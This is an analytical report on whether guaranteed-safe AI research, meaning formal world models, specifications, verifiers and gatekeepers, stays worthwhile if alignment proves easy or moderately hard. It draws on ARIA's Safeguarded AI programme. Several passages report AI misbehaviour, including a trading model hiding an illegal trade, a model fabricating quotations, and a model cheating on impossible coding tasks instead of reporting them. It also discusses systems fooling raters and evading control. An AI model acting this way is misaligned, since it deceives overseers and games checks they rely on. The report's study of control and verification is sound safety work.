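# Is guaranteed-safe AI research still worth it if alignment turns out easy or moderately hard?

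## What guaranteed-safe AI research is, and what easy and moderate alignment mean

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which an AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee that it will stay within stated limits on harm, and outsiders can check the mathematics behind that guarantee. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and grouped under it several research programmes that had developed separately. They take their standard from the exceptionally strict safety certification required for aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices.

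Instead, AI developers mostly train a model on examples and on ratings of its behaviour, then test it and correct the problems they find. Prosaic alignment is the attempt to extend these methods so that more capable systems behave as intended. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this will be enough, partly because a system could recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. Much of the case for guaranteed-safe AI rests on this doubt. If prosaic methods turn out to work, either easily or with a fair amount of extra effort, it is no longer obvious that guaranteed-safe AI research is worth doing.

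### World model, safety specification and verifier

A guarantee of this kind has three components, which a self-driving car can illustrate. The world model is a formal description of how the system's surroundings respond to what it does. For the car, it would cover braking distances on a wet road, how a pedestrian might step off the kerb, and the effect of rain on the sensors. The safety specification is a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, or how likely a harm is allowed to be. For the car, this could be a ranked rulebook in which avoiding a pedestrian outranks staying in lane. The verifier is the procedure that checks whether the car follows the rulebook in the situations the world model describes.

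In the strongest case, the verifier produces a proof certificate, a mathematical object that shows that the property holds and is much easier to check than to find. If no proof is available, the verifier can still meet the definition with an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on such a limit as computation increases. Under the definition, the specification should also encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation, and the world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification, with any simplifications made on the side of caution.

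These demands can be met to different degrees. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for a person to read and check. Ad hoc testing is level 1, automated attack is level 4, and strong guarantees start at level 8. World models range from none at all, through a trained black-box simulator, to models proved faithful to the laws of physics. People are hard to model, so the paper suggests specifying a set of things a person might do instead of predicting what they will do. The verifier then has to show that the specification holds for each one. A wider set gives a more robust guarantee, but presumably also makes the AI system more cautious.

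A guarantee at any level holds only relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate this with a small calculation. Suppose a proof covers a system's behaviour over n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then meets its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in ten thousand, that minimum is about 90 per cent after a thousand steps and about 37 per cent after ten thousand. The whole reduction comes from possible errors in the world model, since the proof is assumed to be correct. Somebody also has to estimate ε from data and judgement, because the proof does not supply it.

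The authors reply that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that building a world model at least puts those beliefs in writing, where others can challenge them. That seems right, but a written assumption can still be false, so they also want monitors to detect signs that the model no longer fits, and a backup system that can bring the car to a safe stop.

### Proof and testing

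Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property in every case the model covers, whereas testing checks only a sample of cases.

A routine can find the midpoint of two non-negative whole numbers by adding them and halving the sum. If the computer stores these numbers in a format whose largest value is 2,147,483,647, the sum of two numbers near that limit won't fit. It wraps round to a negative value, and the midpoint is wrong. A tester who tries ten thousand pairs of everyday size will miss the bug because every answer will be right. There are about 2.3 billion billion possible pairs, so testing them all would take more than seventy years at a billion tests a second.

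A proof that the result always lies between the two inputs fails at the addition, because nothing rules out a sum that is too large. If the programmer instead adds half the difference to the smaller number, the proof works for all pairs at once.

Proofs also have limits, as the same routine shows. A program that returns the smaller number also satisfies the property, but it is useless as a midpoint. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda that followed a meeting of participants from 11 countries, distinguishes verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). Formal proof helps only with verification. It also depends on a trusted base, which is everything the proof takes for granted, such as the proof checker, the hardware and any unverified code. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have already broken into some formally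 verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

The proof checker is the least worrying part of that base. A few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof that took an enormous search to find, so people can let an AI system search for proofs without trusting it or following its reasoning.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes red-teaming, in which experts try to provoke harmful behaviour, as effective at finding weaknesses, but warns that red teams sometimes miss them. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which was evaluated for months, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of release. Formal techniques cannot yet replace testing because, according to the 2026 agenda, current models and methods don't allow them to give strong assurance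 about how frontier systems behave. The agenda names the code that AI writes, the software that surrounds a model, and the measures that contain it as nearer targets. These are ordinary programs, and proofs about them establish little about the model's intentions, so they are of interest even in a world where those intentions are good.

### A scale of difficulty, cut in three

People mean very different things by "alignment is easy", so the phrase needs a definition. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Sammy Martin, 2023) presents a scale based on an informal thread by Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic. Each level is defined by the technique that would be enough to align transformative AI, roughly AI powerful enough to reshape society. The levels are in order of difficulty but not evenly spaced, and later techniques include the earlier ones.

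| World | Level | What is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | Ordinary care: systems follow instructions in their commonsense meaning |
| Easy | 2 | Training on human ratings across a wide range of situations |
| Easy | 3 | Human ratings plus feedback from AI that simulates them (constitutional AI) |
| Moderate | 4 | Scalable oversight: AI tools that help people supervise work they could not judge unaided |
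| Moderate | 5 | Scalable oversight improved by AI systems that do alignment research |
| Moderate | 6 | Oversight with interpretability tools, which look for signs of deception inside the model |
| Hard | 7 | Experiments on contained but potentially catastrophic systems, to learn how misalignment arises |
| Hard | 8 | New theory, worked out before the dangerous systems exist |
| Hard | 9 | A new paradigm in place of deep learning |
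| Hard | 10 | Nothing: alignment is impossible |

The levels are Martin's, but the grouping into easy (1 to 3), moderate (4 to 6) and hard (7 and above) is this report's. Martin also draws a line between levels 3 and 4. Up to level 3, good behaviour under human feedback is good evidence of alignment. From level 4 on, he assumes that a strategically aware system with perfect marks from human raters has probably learned to tell them what they want to hear, so exposing it takes something better than human ratings. The line between moderate and hard is more debatable, since people can still contain the systems at level 7 and learn from them. This report counts level 7 as hard because AI systems at that level routinely defeat every technique from levels 2 to 6, which are the techniques that prosaic alignment has to offer.

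Formal verification appears nowhere on the scale, so the scale can't show whether proofs help only if alignment is hard or at every level of difficulty. The scale also measures only the technical difficulty of alignment, which Martin explicitly distinguishes from the overall difficulty of surviving AI.

Experts disagree about which of these worlds we are in. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) opens with two people who have become much less worried. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work; he thinks current strategies will suffice. David Dalrymple, lead author of the guaranteed-safe AI paper and a programme director at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction in January from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming no further progress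 on alignment. A leading proponent of proofs is now much less worried about the risk they were meant to guard against, so their value in easier worlds is a practical question.

Others in the same article are less reassured. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects a lot to break once they are. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about later ones. The two camps largely agree about present systems but disagree about whether the success will carry over to much more capable ones, a question that evidence from present systems cannot easily settle. Stuart Russell has a separate objection, that companies will not build safe AI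 without regulation, though he thinks it is possible.

### What stays dangerous when models do as they are told

In *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%* (2026), Liron Shapira interviews Alex Turner, who believes that technical alignment research is going better than expected but still puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25 per cent. These views can be consistent, because a system that does exactly what someone asks can do a great deal of damage.

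Misuse is the most obvious route. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, records that criminal groups and state-associated attackers actively use general-purpose AI in their operations. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. It is uncertain whether attackers or defenders gain more from this skill. According to Casper and colleagues, new AI capabilities have raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. They also estimate that models whose weights anyone can download trail the frontier by only 3 to 12 months. Users can tamper with those models and run them without oversight. Good alignment at the leading companies does not protect against a model that someone else has retrained for harm.

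Software can have flaws even when nobody intends harm. Existing infrastructure is full of bugs, and even aligned AI systems write flawed code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that current techniques lower the failure rate, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require.

Reckless deployment is a danger even if alignment is easy. At level 1, the easiest on his scale, Martin lists the risk that someone trains a powerful model towards a badly specified or antisocial goal, whether on purpose or through poor oversight. Casper and colleagues judge that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods.

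Structural pressures can produce a similar result even if no single actor is careless. Competition may push firms to train and deploy systems that pursue crude targets, such as a company's share price or users' reported satisfaction. Each system does what its owner trained it to do, but their combined effect serves nobody very well. The speed of AI development adds to the pressure by rewarding firms that put pace ahead of risk management.

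Martin concludes from this that easy worlds call for more resources on misuse, economic effects and geopolitics. He reasons that the risk of people misusing aligned transformative AI does not depend on how difficult alignment was, so misuse is a relatively bigger problem the easier alignment is. Suppose, for illustration, that misuse carries a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe. If misalignment adds 16 percentage points, misuse makes up a fifth of the total risk. If misalignment adds only 1 point, misuse makes up four fifths, though its own risk is still 4 per cent. Easy alignment is therefore a reason to shift effort towards misuse, but it doesn't follow that a given piece of work against misuse prevents more harm than it would if alignment were hard.

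A proof could also help more with some of the four dangers than with others. It can directly remove a software flaw and close some of the openings that attackers use. It helps much less when a firm chooses a bad target for its AI and then meets that target.

### Five things the research produces

Guaranteed-safe AI research produces several quite different things, so it is hard to say whether the field as a whole would keep its value if alignment turned out easy or moderately hard.

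The most ambitious is the gatekeeper regime, in which a verified layer lets a powerful AI act only in ways proved to meet a specification. It needs high-quality versions of all three components, plus the monitors and backup systems described above. Its main purpose is to let people use an AI that nobody has good grounds to trust.

Proof tools are more general. They include programs that search for proofs, proof checkers, libraries of formal mathematics, and systems that translate ordinary mathematical text into a form a machine can check. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that much of the work will only need to be done once, and that when good specifications and scalable methods exist, checking the next system should take far less effort than checking the one before.

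Verified software is code with a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification. The paper's examples include translating programs from C into Rust, a safer language, with proof that the new version does the same job and lacks certain classes of security hole. It also proposes gradually replacing buggy legacy code and building machines that nobody can log into without the correct credentials.

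Formal models could extend the same approach from software to physical systems. A DNA synthesiser that refuses every dangerous sequence needs a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. The paper also describes possible models of the human body for medical diagnosis and of the climate for geoengineering. These projects vary enormously in difficulty. The paper includes synthesisers that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens among the "low-hanging fruit", but judging whether any new sequence could cause harm requires a lot of biology that nobody has formalised.

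Finally, a research programme trains more people to do verification, which Dalrymple and colleagues describe as highly specialised labour even for fairly simple properties of software. These people also learn to tell a good specification from one that a useless program would satisfy.

The paper argues that secure software, verified sensors and remote off-switches would bring benefits even if the most ambitious proposals prove infeasible. That argument applies if guaranteed-safe AI fails. If it succeeds but nobody turns out to need the gatekeeper, the worth of each product depends on what people would otherwise have used.

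## The view that the research pays off only if alignment is hard

Of the five products, the gatekeeper depends most on alignment being hard. Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), an early version of the thesis for his programme at ARIA, describes how it would work. If the AI behind the gate turns out to be trustworthy, that alone would not show that the research was a waste.

### What tests leave open

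Dalrymple starts from how developers decide whether to release a model. An evaluator asks it a finite set of questions, samples the answers and estimates how often they are unsafe. If the rate is low enough, the developer releases it. If 10,000 randomly chosen questions produce no unsafe answers, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate for questions drawn the same way is below about 3 in 10,000. But users will phrase requests in ways the evaluator never thought of, and the estimate doesn't cover those. They will also write software that calls the model repeatedly and feeds its answers back to it, which creates vastly more untested situations.

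Dalrymple wants a stronger kind of statement. Let I be the family of all plausible conditions C in which the system might start work. He asks for a proof that

P(unsafe course of events | C) ≤ p, for every C in I.

Dalrymple's bound must hold "for every" condition, so a low average failure rate is not enough to meet it. A system that is safe in 9,999 out of 10,000 equally likely conditions and certain to cause a disaster in the remaining one has an average failure rate of 0.01 per cent. It would easily pass a test that requires an average below 1 per cent, but it would fail Dalrymple's bound for any p below 100 per cent.

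Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023) describes an alignment problem in which an AI may learn a goal that matches the intended one in every situation its developers tested but differs from it elsewhere. Dalrymple holds that only an argument about all situations can rule this out, though he expects the argument only to bound the probability, because nobody knows enough about the world to exclude every unlucky coincidence. He also expects a superintelligent system to be able to fool the people who rate its plans. He would therefore keep such a system contained and release only plans that solve a limited task over a limited period and provably meet the safety criteria.

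### How the gatekeeper works

Balancing an electricity grid is one of the first uses Dalrymple had in mind, and it shows what each part of the workflow would do.

People and AI systems begin by writing the world model and the specification together. Developers adapt several copies of a frontier model for this work and limit them to roughly human ability. Some copies use scientific papers, measurements and conversations with grid engineers to draft the parts of the world model that describe how demand varies, what each line can carry and how a fault spreads. Another copy helps the people affected discuss which risks they accept, and turns the discussion into numbers. Every proposed change goes into a version-control system like the ones programmers use, where people review it. Dalrymple explains in the comments under *A list of core AI safety problems* that all argument about what is acceptable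 should happen at this stage, with assistants no smarter than people, so that a superintelligent system never gets to argue about values.

One specification in the thesis requires a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that, with the AI in control, anyone is harmed who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. This comparison excludes accidents that would have happened anyway. For a grid, though, someone has to define "doing nothing", because a grid that nobody controls soon fails.

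Next, the AI produces a controller for the grid and a proof certificate showing that the controller meets the specification. Dalrymple allows the AI systems used in this step to be far more capable than people. Training rewards the controller for being easy to verify as well as for doing its job, while another AI searches for the proof.

A formally verified proof checker then examines the certificate, so the AI that found the proof doesn't need to be honest. Knowing whether the world model describes the real grid still depends on the engineers who reviewed it.

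If the proof fails, the checker returns an error message or a counterexample, such as a storm that takes out two lines, after which the controller overloads a third. The developers can add this case to the training data and try again. If they never find a good enough proof, the controller stays contained, so they lose the use of it but safety is unchanged. Dalrymple calls this outcome "a flop rather than a foom", where "foom" is slang for a runaway increase in an AI's power.

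Even after a successful check, representatives of the people affected still decide whether the expected benefits exceed the remaining risks. In one design that Dalrymple considers, checking also continues after deployment. Before each action, the verifier must certify that a simple backup controller could still very likely return the grid to a safe state afterwards. If the verifier cannot certify this in time, the backup takes over. The backup can very likely recover from that point because the verifier certified this before the previous action.

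Dalrymple reports a common objection that safety guarantees for AI are either impossible, or would take too long and give too little value compared with using frontier models directly. His programme set out to answer this with a demonstration in at least one narrow field where safeguarded AI would beat existing operations on both performance and robustness, and where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

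### The claim that proof is the only path

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro go further in *Provably safe systems* (2023), arguing that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. They would deploy AGI only as code that carries a proof of its compliance, on hardware that can't run anything else. They would let AI write the code and the proof, but not the program that checks the proof.

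Dalrymple would deploy a neural network trained to be verifiable. Tegmark and Omohundro think the insides of neural networks are mostly too messy to verify, so they want other AI tools to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example. A network learned to add binary numbers, an automated tool turned its method into a Python program, and the researchers proved that the program adds all numbers correctly.

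Tegmark and Omohundro base their argument for "only" on Gödel's completeness theorem, under which a statement that is true in every model of a theory has a proof. They reason that because a computer has a finite number of states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. A powerful enough AGI may find that way, and will use it if the AGI is malicious or a malicious person controls it. They admit that a system could be safe without anyone having written the proof down, but people would then have to rely on evidence, which a clever adversary can manipulate.

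The step from Gödel shows only that a proof exists whenever the property holds in the formal model. The proof could be far too long for anyone to find, so a failed search does not reveal a flaw. The last step matters more here, because it depends on a malicious AGI or person. If alignment is easy, only the malicious person is left. Tegmark and Omohundro take that person seriously, pointing out that the weights of one Meta model leaked within a week and that someone altered an open-source chatbot to give it the goal of destroying humanity. So their case does not rest entirely on hard alignment. But societies already hold off human attackers with defences that nobody has proved correct. Although AGI would make those attackers stronger, the "only path" claim is much harder to defend if they are the only threat.

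In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark also proposes outlawing AGI that lacks provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds, just as the law forbids companies to sell a drug without figures on its side effects. The comparison supports requiring quantitative bounds rather than provable ones, because drug companies get their figures from clinical trials on a sample of patients. By that standard, good test statistics might be enough for an AGI too. *Provably safe systems* proposes a stricter rule that would require providers of powerful hardware to ensure that it runs only code with a proof. If alignment were easy, such a law could hold back an AGI that was safe even without a proof.

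### From easy alignment to wasted research

The argument that the research would then be a waste can be set out like this:

1. The gatekeeper earns its cost by stopping AI systems from taking misaligned actions.
2. If alignment is easy, there are few misaligned actions to stop.
3. The gatekeeper's restrictions then only slow useful work.
4. The rest of guaranteed-safe AI research has value only as a means to the gatekeeper.
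5. So if alignment is easy, the research is a waste.

This argument is a reconstruction, though some of its steps have advocates. The idea that the gatekeeper exists to stop misaligned action is close to Dalrymple's view. *A list of core AI safety problems* offers the gatekeeper as an answer to misgeneralised goals and to AI that fools its supervisors, but Dalrymple doesn't claim that it has no other benefit. If alignment is easy, then nearly by definition there is little misaligned action to stop, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that we live in roughly that world. The complaint about slow work resembles the objection that Dalrymple reports, although people can make that objection without thinking alignment is easy. Premise 4 is entirely a reconstruction, and Dalrymple and colleagues in effect reject it, since they count secure software and verified sensors as benefits in their own right.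 Without that premise, the argument applies only to the gatekeeper.

The losses from needless restrictions could still be very large. Dalrymple sketches a model in which rival powers choose whether to use superhuman AI only under quantitative guarantees until the most dangerous period is over. He thinks an agreement could hold if that period lasted less than 15 years and the restricted AI delivered more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI. He presents these figures as conditions for an agreement, not as a forecast of the losses. But parties who accepted the worst of those terms would give up almost 95 per cent of AI's value for almost 15 years, and would get very little in return if alignment was easy all along.

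### Garriga-Alonso's case for moving on

Garriga-Alonso (2025) argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that intent alignment, in which an AI tries to do what its developers want, is basically happening already. An earlier post, *Alignment By Default*, put the chance that ordinary AI development would produce aligned systems at only about 10 per cent.

The old worry was that training an AI hard on an imperfect measure of success would give it goals that people do not share. Garriga-Alonso says that companies are doing more and more of this training, and that their models follow developers' intentions better. In one experiment he discusses, a model acting as a stock trader made an illegal trade under pressure and hid it. He thinks the model had inferred that its managers wanted the trade, and he notes that clear instructions against such behaviour almost eliminated it. In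 another experiment he cites, researchers trained a model against a lie detector and cut its rate of lying from 25 to 5 per cent. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and he points out that nobody has caught one planning there to take over the world. He expects each aligned model to help supervise the next.

Garriga-Alonso would continue the obvious alignment work, watch for warning signs, and move the remaining effort to other problems, including animal suffering, the welfare of digital minds, bioterrorism, and the risk of one person seizing power permanently. He doesn't mention formal proof, and he thinks memory-safe languages and similar tools can deal with most of the software security problem. His post supports the claim that there is little misalignment to prevent, and he names other causes that could use the money, but he doesn't argue that verified software or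 better proof tools would be worthless.

In the comments, some readers disputed his description of current models. One had asked a model for quotations from a scanned document, and it invented them, then invented more when he insisted on real ones. Garriga-Alonso called this a reliability problem but admitted that it shifted his view a little. Another reader cited Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model cheated on impossible programming tasks 35 per cent of the time, even when told to report the problem instead.

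Others doubted that good behaviour now tells us much about later systems, because weak systems have no reason to consider a takeover they couldn't carry out. One commenter compared this to a chess program, which steers towards good endgames only once it can recognise them. Another added that the first model able to take over might leave no chance to learn from the failure. Garriga-Alonso replied that current models have read all about the advantages of seizing power and freely reveal other bad thoughts, so thoughts of seizing power should have shown up by now. That is a fair point about models whose reasoning people can read. But he agreed that it is an open question whether alignment lasts in systems that go on learning after release, because nobody has been able to test it. In September 2026, a commenter wrote that the post has not aged well, but gave no reasons.

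These objections only challenge his belief that alignment is easy. Two other comments bear on what proofs would be worth if he were right. One reader pointed out that every other laboratory, including state-run ones, would have to adopt whatever works. Another thought the main danger now was that someone would use AI to take over the world. In both cases, there would still be dangerous actions to stop even if the leading companies knew how to align their models. A gatekeeper would stop those actions only if the people in charge of the system chose to install it, which an aspiring dictator presumably would not.

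### Which parts of the research the argument reaches

A gatekeeper blocks any plan that lacks a proof of safety, regardless of why the plan might be dangerous. Even an aligned AI controlling a power grid could overload a line in a kind of storm that its training didn't cover. Dalrymple looked for applications where AI is currently too unreliable to use. A guarantee could make AI usable there, so the restrictions could enable useful work as well as slow it.

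The gatekeeper can also prevent some misuse. Tegmark and Omohundro note that no user can talk an AI into doing something it provably cannot do. It protects less well against whoever writes the rules. Dalrymple concedes that someone could add a detailed model of how people respond to language and get a system that manipulates them. He also warns in his thesis that the programme's machine-learning work, if it succeeded, would make accidents rarer but misuse of AI substantially easier, so he wanted it done in secret.

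So even the gatekeeper would keep some value in an easy world, mostly for physical systems where mistakes do serious damage and engineers can write down what safety means. For a general assistant that people already have good reason to trust, the argument that the research would be wasted looks largely right. Nobody knows how to specify harmless advice, and the gatekeeper would delay work that was nearly always fine. It would be more useful in a moderate world, where a system can earn perfect marks from human raters while hiding its aims. A proof requirement could block that system's plans before better oversight exposes it. But by assumption that oversight eventually works, and a gatekeeper that arrived after it would add much less.

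The argument fails for the other four products because they plainly matter for more than building the gatekeeper. A thief can break in through a flaw in a login program without a misaligned AI, and Tegmark and Omohundro use this kind of flaw as an example of a problem that is easy to specify. Proof tools help whoever writes that software, and they help mathematicians too. A formal model of the grid could help human planners compare designs even if no AI ever controls it. People trained in verification remain useful to the extent that these kinds of work are.

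ARIA has already shifted its funding in this direction, announcing on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page a sharper focus on mathematical tools and cybersecurity. It attributes the change to the rapid advance of frontier AI, not to a judgement about how hard alignment is. Still, the change shows that a funder can drop much of the original plan and still want the tools.

None of this shows how much the four products are worth. A verified program can be useful and still not be worth its cost if a safer programming language would have prevented most of the same break-ins for less money.

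### Unused insurance

Defenders of the gatekeeper can also reply that building it is reasonable even if it never stops a bad action. A decision has to be judged by what people knew when they made it, and nobody today knows how hard alignment will be. Buying fire insurance is reasonable for the same reason, even if the house never burns down.

Tegmark and Omohundro draw a related distinction between a world that turns out to be safe and one in which people have extremely high confidence that it is safe. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* predicts that ordinary methods will leave a fairly ambiguous situation, in which developers must either gamble on deploying superhuman AI or hold it back. If the AI is in fact aligned, holding it back is a loss, which a proof could prevent by showing that a particular use is safe. A gatekeeper would then speed up useful work if alignment were easy, as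 long as nobody knew that it was.

The reply also separates the cost of research from the burden of restrictions. If strong evidence arrives that alignment is easy, developers who have a working gatekeeper can choose not to use it and lose only what was spent on the research. Tegmark's law would remove that choice, at least for systems without some other kind of quantitative bounds.

But the research, like any insurance, can cost more than it is worth. Suppose, for illustration, that it would cut the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points if alignment is hard and by nothing if alignment is easy. If the two cases are equally likely, the expected reduction is 1 point. If the chance that alignment is hard is only 5 per cent, the expected reduction falls to 0.1 point, while the research costs just as much and other precautions compete for the same money. Even if alignment is hard, the research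 helps only if the gatekeeper works, is ready in time and reaches the people who need it.

Apart from the benefit of resolving doubt, the insurance reply bases the research's value entirely on the chance that alignment is hard. Fire insurance, even at a good price, pays nothing if the house never burns. Likewise, the insurance reply can justify starting the research now, but it gives no reason to expect a benefit if alignment turns out to be easy.

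## The view that it pays off whether alignment is easy or hard

Some supporters of guaranteed-safe AI research see it as more than insurance against alignment being hard. They argue that proof tools and verified systems would protect society even if every model from the leading companies did exactly what its developers intended.

### Why a proof works against any attacker

Suppose a water company controls its pumps with a program that receives commands over the internet. If the program is badly written, an overlong message can overwrite memory outside the space set aside for it, and an attacker who finds the right message can take over the pumps. A proof that no message can do this holds whether the attacker is a criminal, an obedient AI working for one, or an AI with aims of its own, so the company doesn't need to know which it will face.

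Attackers can still get around the proof by stealing an engineer's password or breaking into an unverified program on the same machine. The protection is probably weakest against a very capable AI, which would find more ways around it.

On this view, the value of the research depends less on how hard alignment is. In the earlier illustration, a gatekeeper cut the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, but only if alignment was hard. Suppose that, for the same money, verified infrastructure would cut it by 0.3 points however hard alignment is, by preventing misuse, and by another 0.5 points if alignment is hard. If there is a 50 per cent chance that alignment is hard, the expected reduction is 1 point from the gatekeeper and 0.55 from the infrastructure. If the chance is only 5 per cent, the gatekeeper gives 0.1 and the infrastructure about 0.33. The two are equal at 20 per cent. These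 numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the view rests on the benefit from preventing misuse, which doesn't depend on alignment.

### The argument for resilience

Verified software is one part of resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm done with or by AI. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives three reasons why safeguards inside the models are not enough. Advanced AI is getting cheaper to develop, so small groups and perhaps individuals will be able to build dangerous models. Developers can leave safeguards out, and users can often remove them or get around them with prompts. Many skills can be used for both good and harm, so a developer who stops a model from finding software flaws denies that skill to defenders as well as attackers.

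None of these reasons involves a model with aims of its own. They would all hold even if any developer who wanted an aligned model could easily get one.

The essay divides action outside the model into avoidance, defence and remedy, and uses AI-written phishing emails as its example. Laws and better detection can discourage people from sending them, spam filters and public awareness can stop them from working, and insurance can repay some of the victims' losses. Proofs can supply only a small part of this resilience. Formal verification belongs mainly to defence, and it would do little against phishing because victims hand over their passwords voluntarily.

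The same goes for the essay's comparison with road safety. Seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving made road deaths fall from around 1970, even though the number of vehicles kept growing. That is a good reason to prepare the surroundings of a dangerous technology as well as the technology itself, but not to prefer proofs, since engineers developed crumple zones by crash-testing cars.

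Nora Ammann, who helped run ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme from the start and now directs it, has argued for resilience in this broad sense. In a talk for the Foresight Institute, she suggests that as intelligence becomes abundant, it will expose weaknesses in the complex systems modern life depends on and worsen some existing ones. She asks which technologies and institutions society should speed up first to prevent shocks, limit the damage and adapt afterwards. She also sees resilience as a condition for lasting progress. Ammann co-wrote the paper that coined "gradual disempowerment" for a slow loss of human influence as AI takes over more work and decisions. This could happen even if each system obeyed its owner.

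The Future of Life Institute's January 2026 podcast *How to Avoid Two AI Catastrophes* is about domination and chaos. In it, Ammann covers both rogue AI and runaway competition, and considers how to steer a slow takeoff, in which AI transforms society gradually. She discusses using formal guarantees and secure code to support critical infrastructure and research done by AI, and using AI to help parties with conflicting interests bargain. The assumption of a slow takeoff matters for verified software in particular, because such software protects people only once they have installed it.

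### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's programme is the best test of whether research designed for untrustworthy AI has other uses, because the programme's purpose has already changed. Its original demonstrations were also meant to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

The change began in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, had also exceeded expectations. ARIA dropped its planned machine-learning track because Dalrymple now expected ordinary AI development to supply many of the same abilities soon. It broadened the proof toolkit, which had been meant mainly for controllers of physical systems, to also cover software,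 hardware and groups of AI agents whose work people can audit.

Dalrymple had in mind a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send signals over dedicated wires, but many now send them over the internet, where more and more people can mount sophisticated attacks. He also chose information technology because it gives faster results, which mattered if AI changed society sooner than he had planned for.

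ARIA then moved the programme's applications towards cybersecurity. The original applications were meant to demonstrate a way of using AI that was much safer than open access to a general-purpose chat model. But according to ARIA's programme page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available. A safer way of using AI reduces the danger much less if the riskier way is also available to everyone.

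In May 2026, Ammann's second version of the programme thesis gave two reasons for the new direction. Frontier AI had progressed faster than ARIA expected when it wrote the first version, so ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning into tools. Timely international consensus on a gatekeeper had also become less likely, so the programme would focus on improving societal resilience instead.

ARIA redirected the research without concluding that alignment was unlikely to be hard. Neither of its reasons shows that alignment is easy. Faster progress could make misalignment more urgent, and a lack of international agreement is not direct evidence of how models behave. The thesis lists as open questions whether alignment methods will keep working as capabilities advance and whether ARIA should assume that frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

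Dalrymple himself connected the second reason more closely to alignment in a July 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Alignment with Awakening*. He thinks the chance of an agreement to slow down frontier AI has gone because prosaic alignment is going well, so each side now has less to fear from its own AI than from a rival who secretly breaks the agreement. He also blames a Chinese effort to overcome the country's dependence on foreign chipmaking machines, which makes waiting look riskier to both sides. He gave these personal views after stepping down as director.

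Much of the research carried over. ARIA promised that the existing tool-building teams would keep the same contracts, funding and objectives. In June 2026 it listed 22 funded theory projects, which were still meant to define languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. That mathematics apparently serves both the new aim and the old one. But ARIA may still get less from the work than it first hoped, so the change of course doesn't show how valuable the work is now.

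### What the new programme builds

Ammann's thesis starts from the observation that AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, while people's ability to verify it has not kept pace. Society could therefore suffer security incidents that nobody prevents and miss out on useful applications that nobody adopts because they can't trust them. The second loss is greatest if AI is in fact trustworthy.

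Most of the work so far is on tools. Real systems need several kinds of mathematics to describe them. A power grid, for example, has switches that are either on or off, currents that vary continuously and demand that is partly random. One group of researchers is looking for a common language in which people and AI systems can combine all of these in one model. Ammann compares this goal to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind SQL databases.

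A second group is building a proof database for many AI agents working at once. It would store a theorem only after checking its proof, and would record failed attempts. It would also store certificates for systems too complicated for a conventional proof. One such certificate is a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state of a system a number that must fall at every step until the system settles. For example, if a controller halves an error x at each step, then V(x) = x² falls to a quarter of its value each time, wherever the system starts, so the error shrinks towards zero. The checker only has to confirm that V falls from every state other than zero, without tracing whole paths. If the controller is a neural network, finding a suitable V by hand may be hopeless, so the group plans to train another network to propose one.

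As AI does more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, and a third group is working on ways to help people write and review these. The last group studies partly political questions, such as who decides how much risk is acceptable. It also studies how a regulator can know that a company's proof refers to the system the company delivered.

The applications start with cybersecurity, where the thesis cites earlier American work on verified software that held up under attack. Later ones could include medical devices, transport and supply chains. For scientific models, such as climate or epidemic models, the tools would only make the models easier to audit and check them for consistency, not certify that they are correct.

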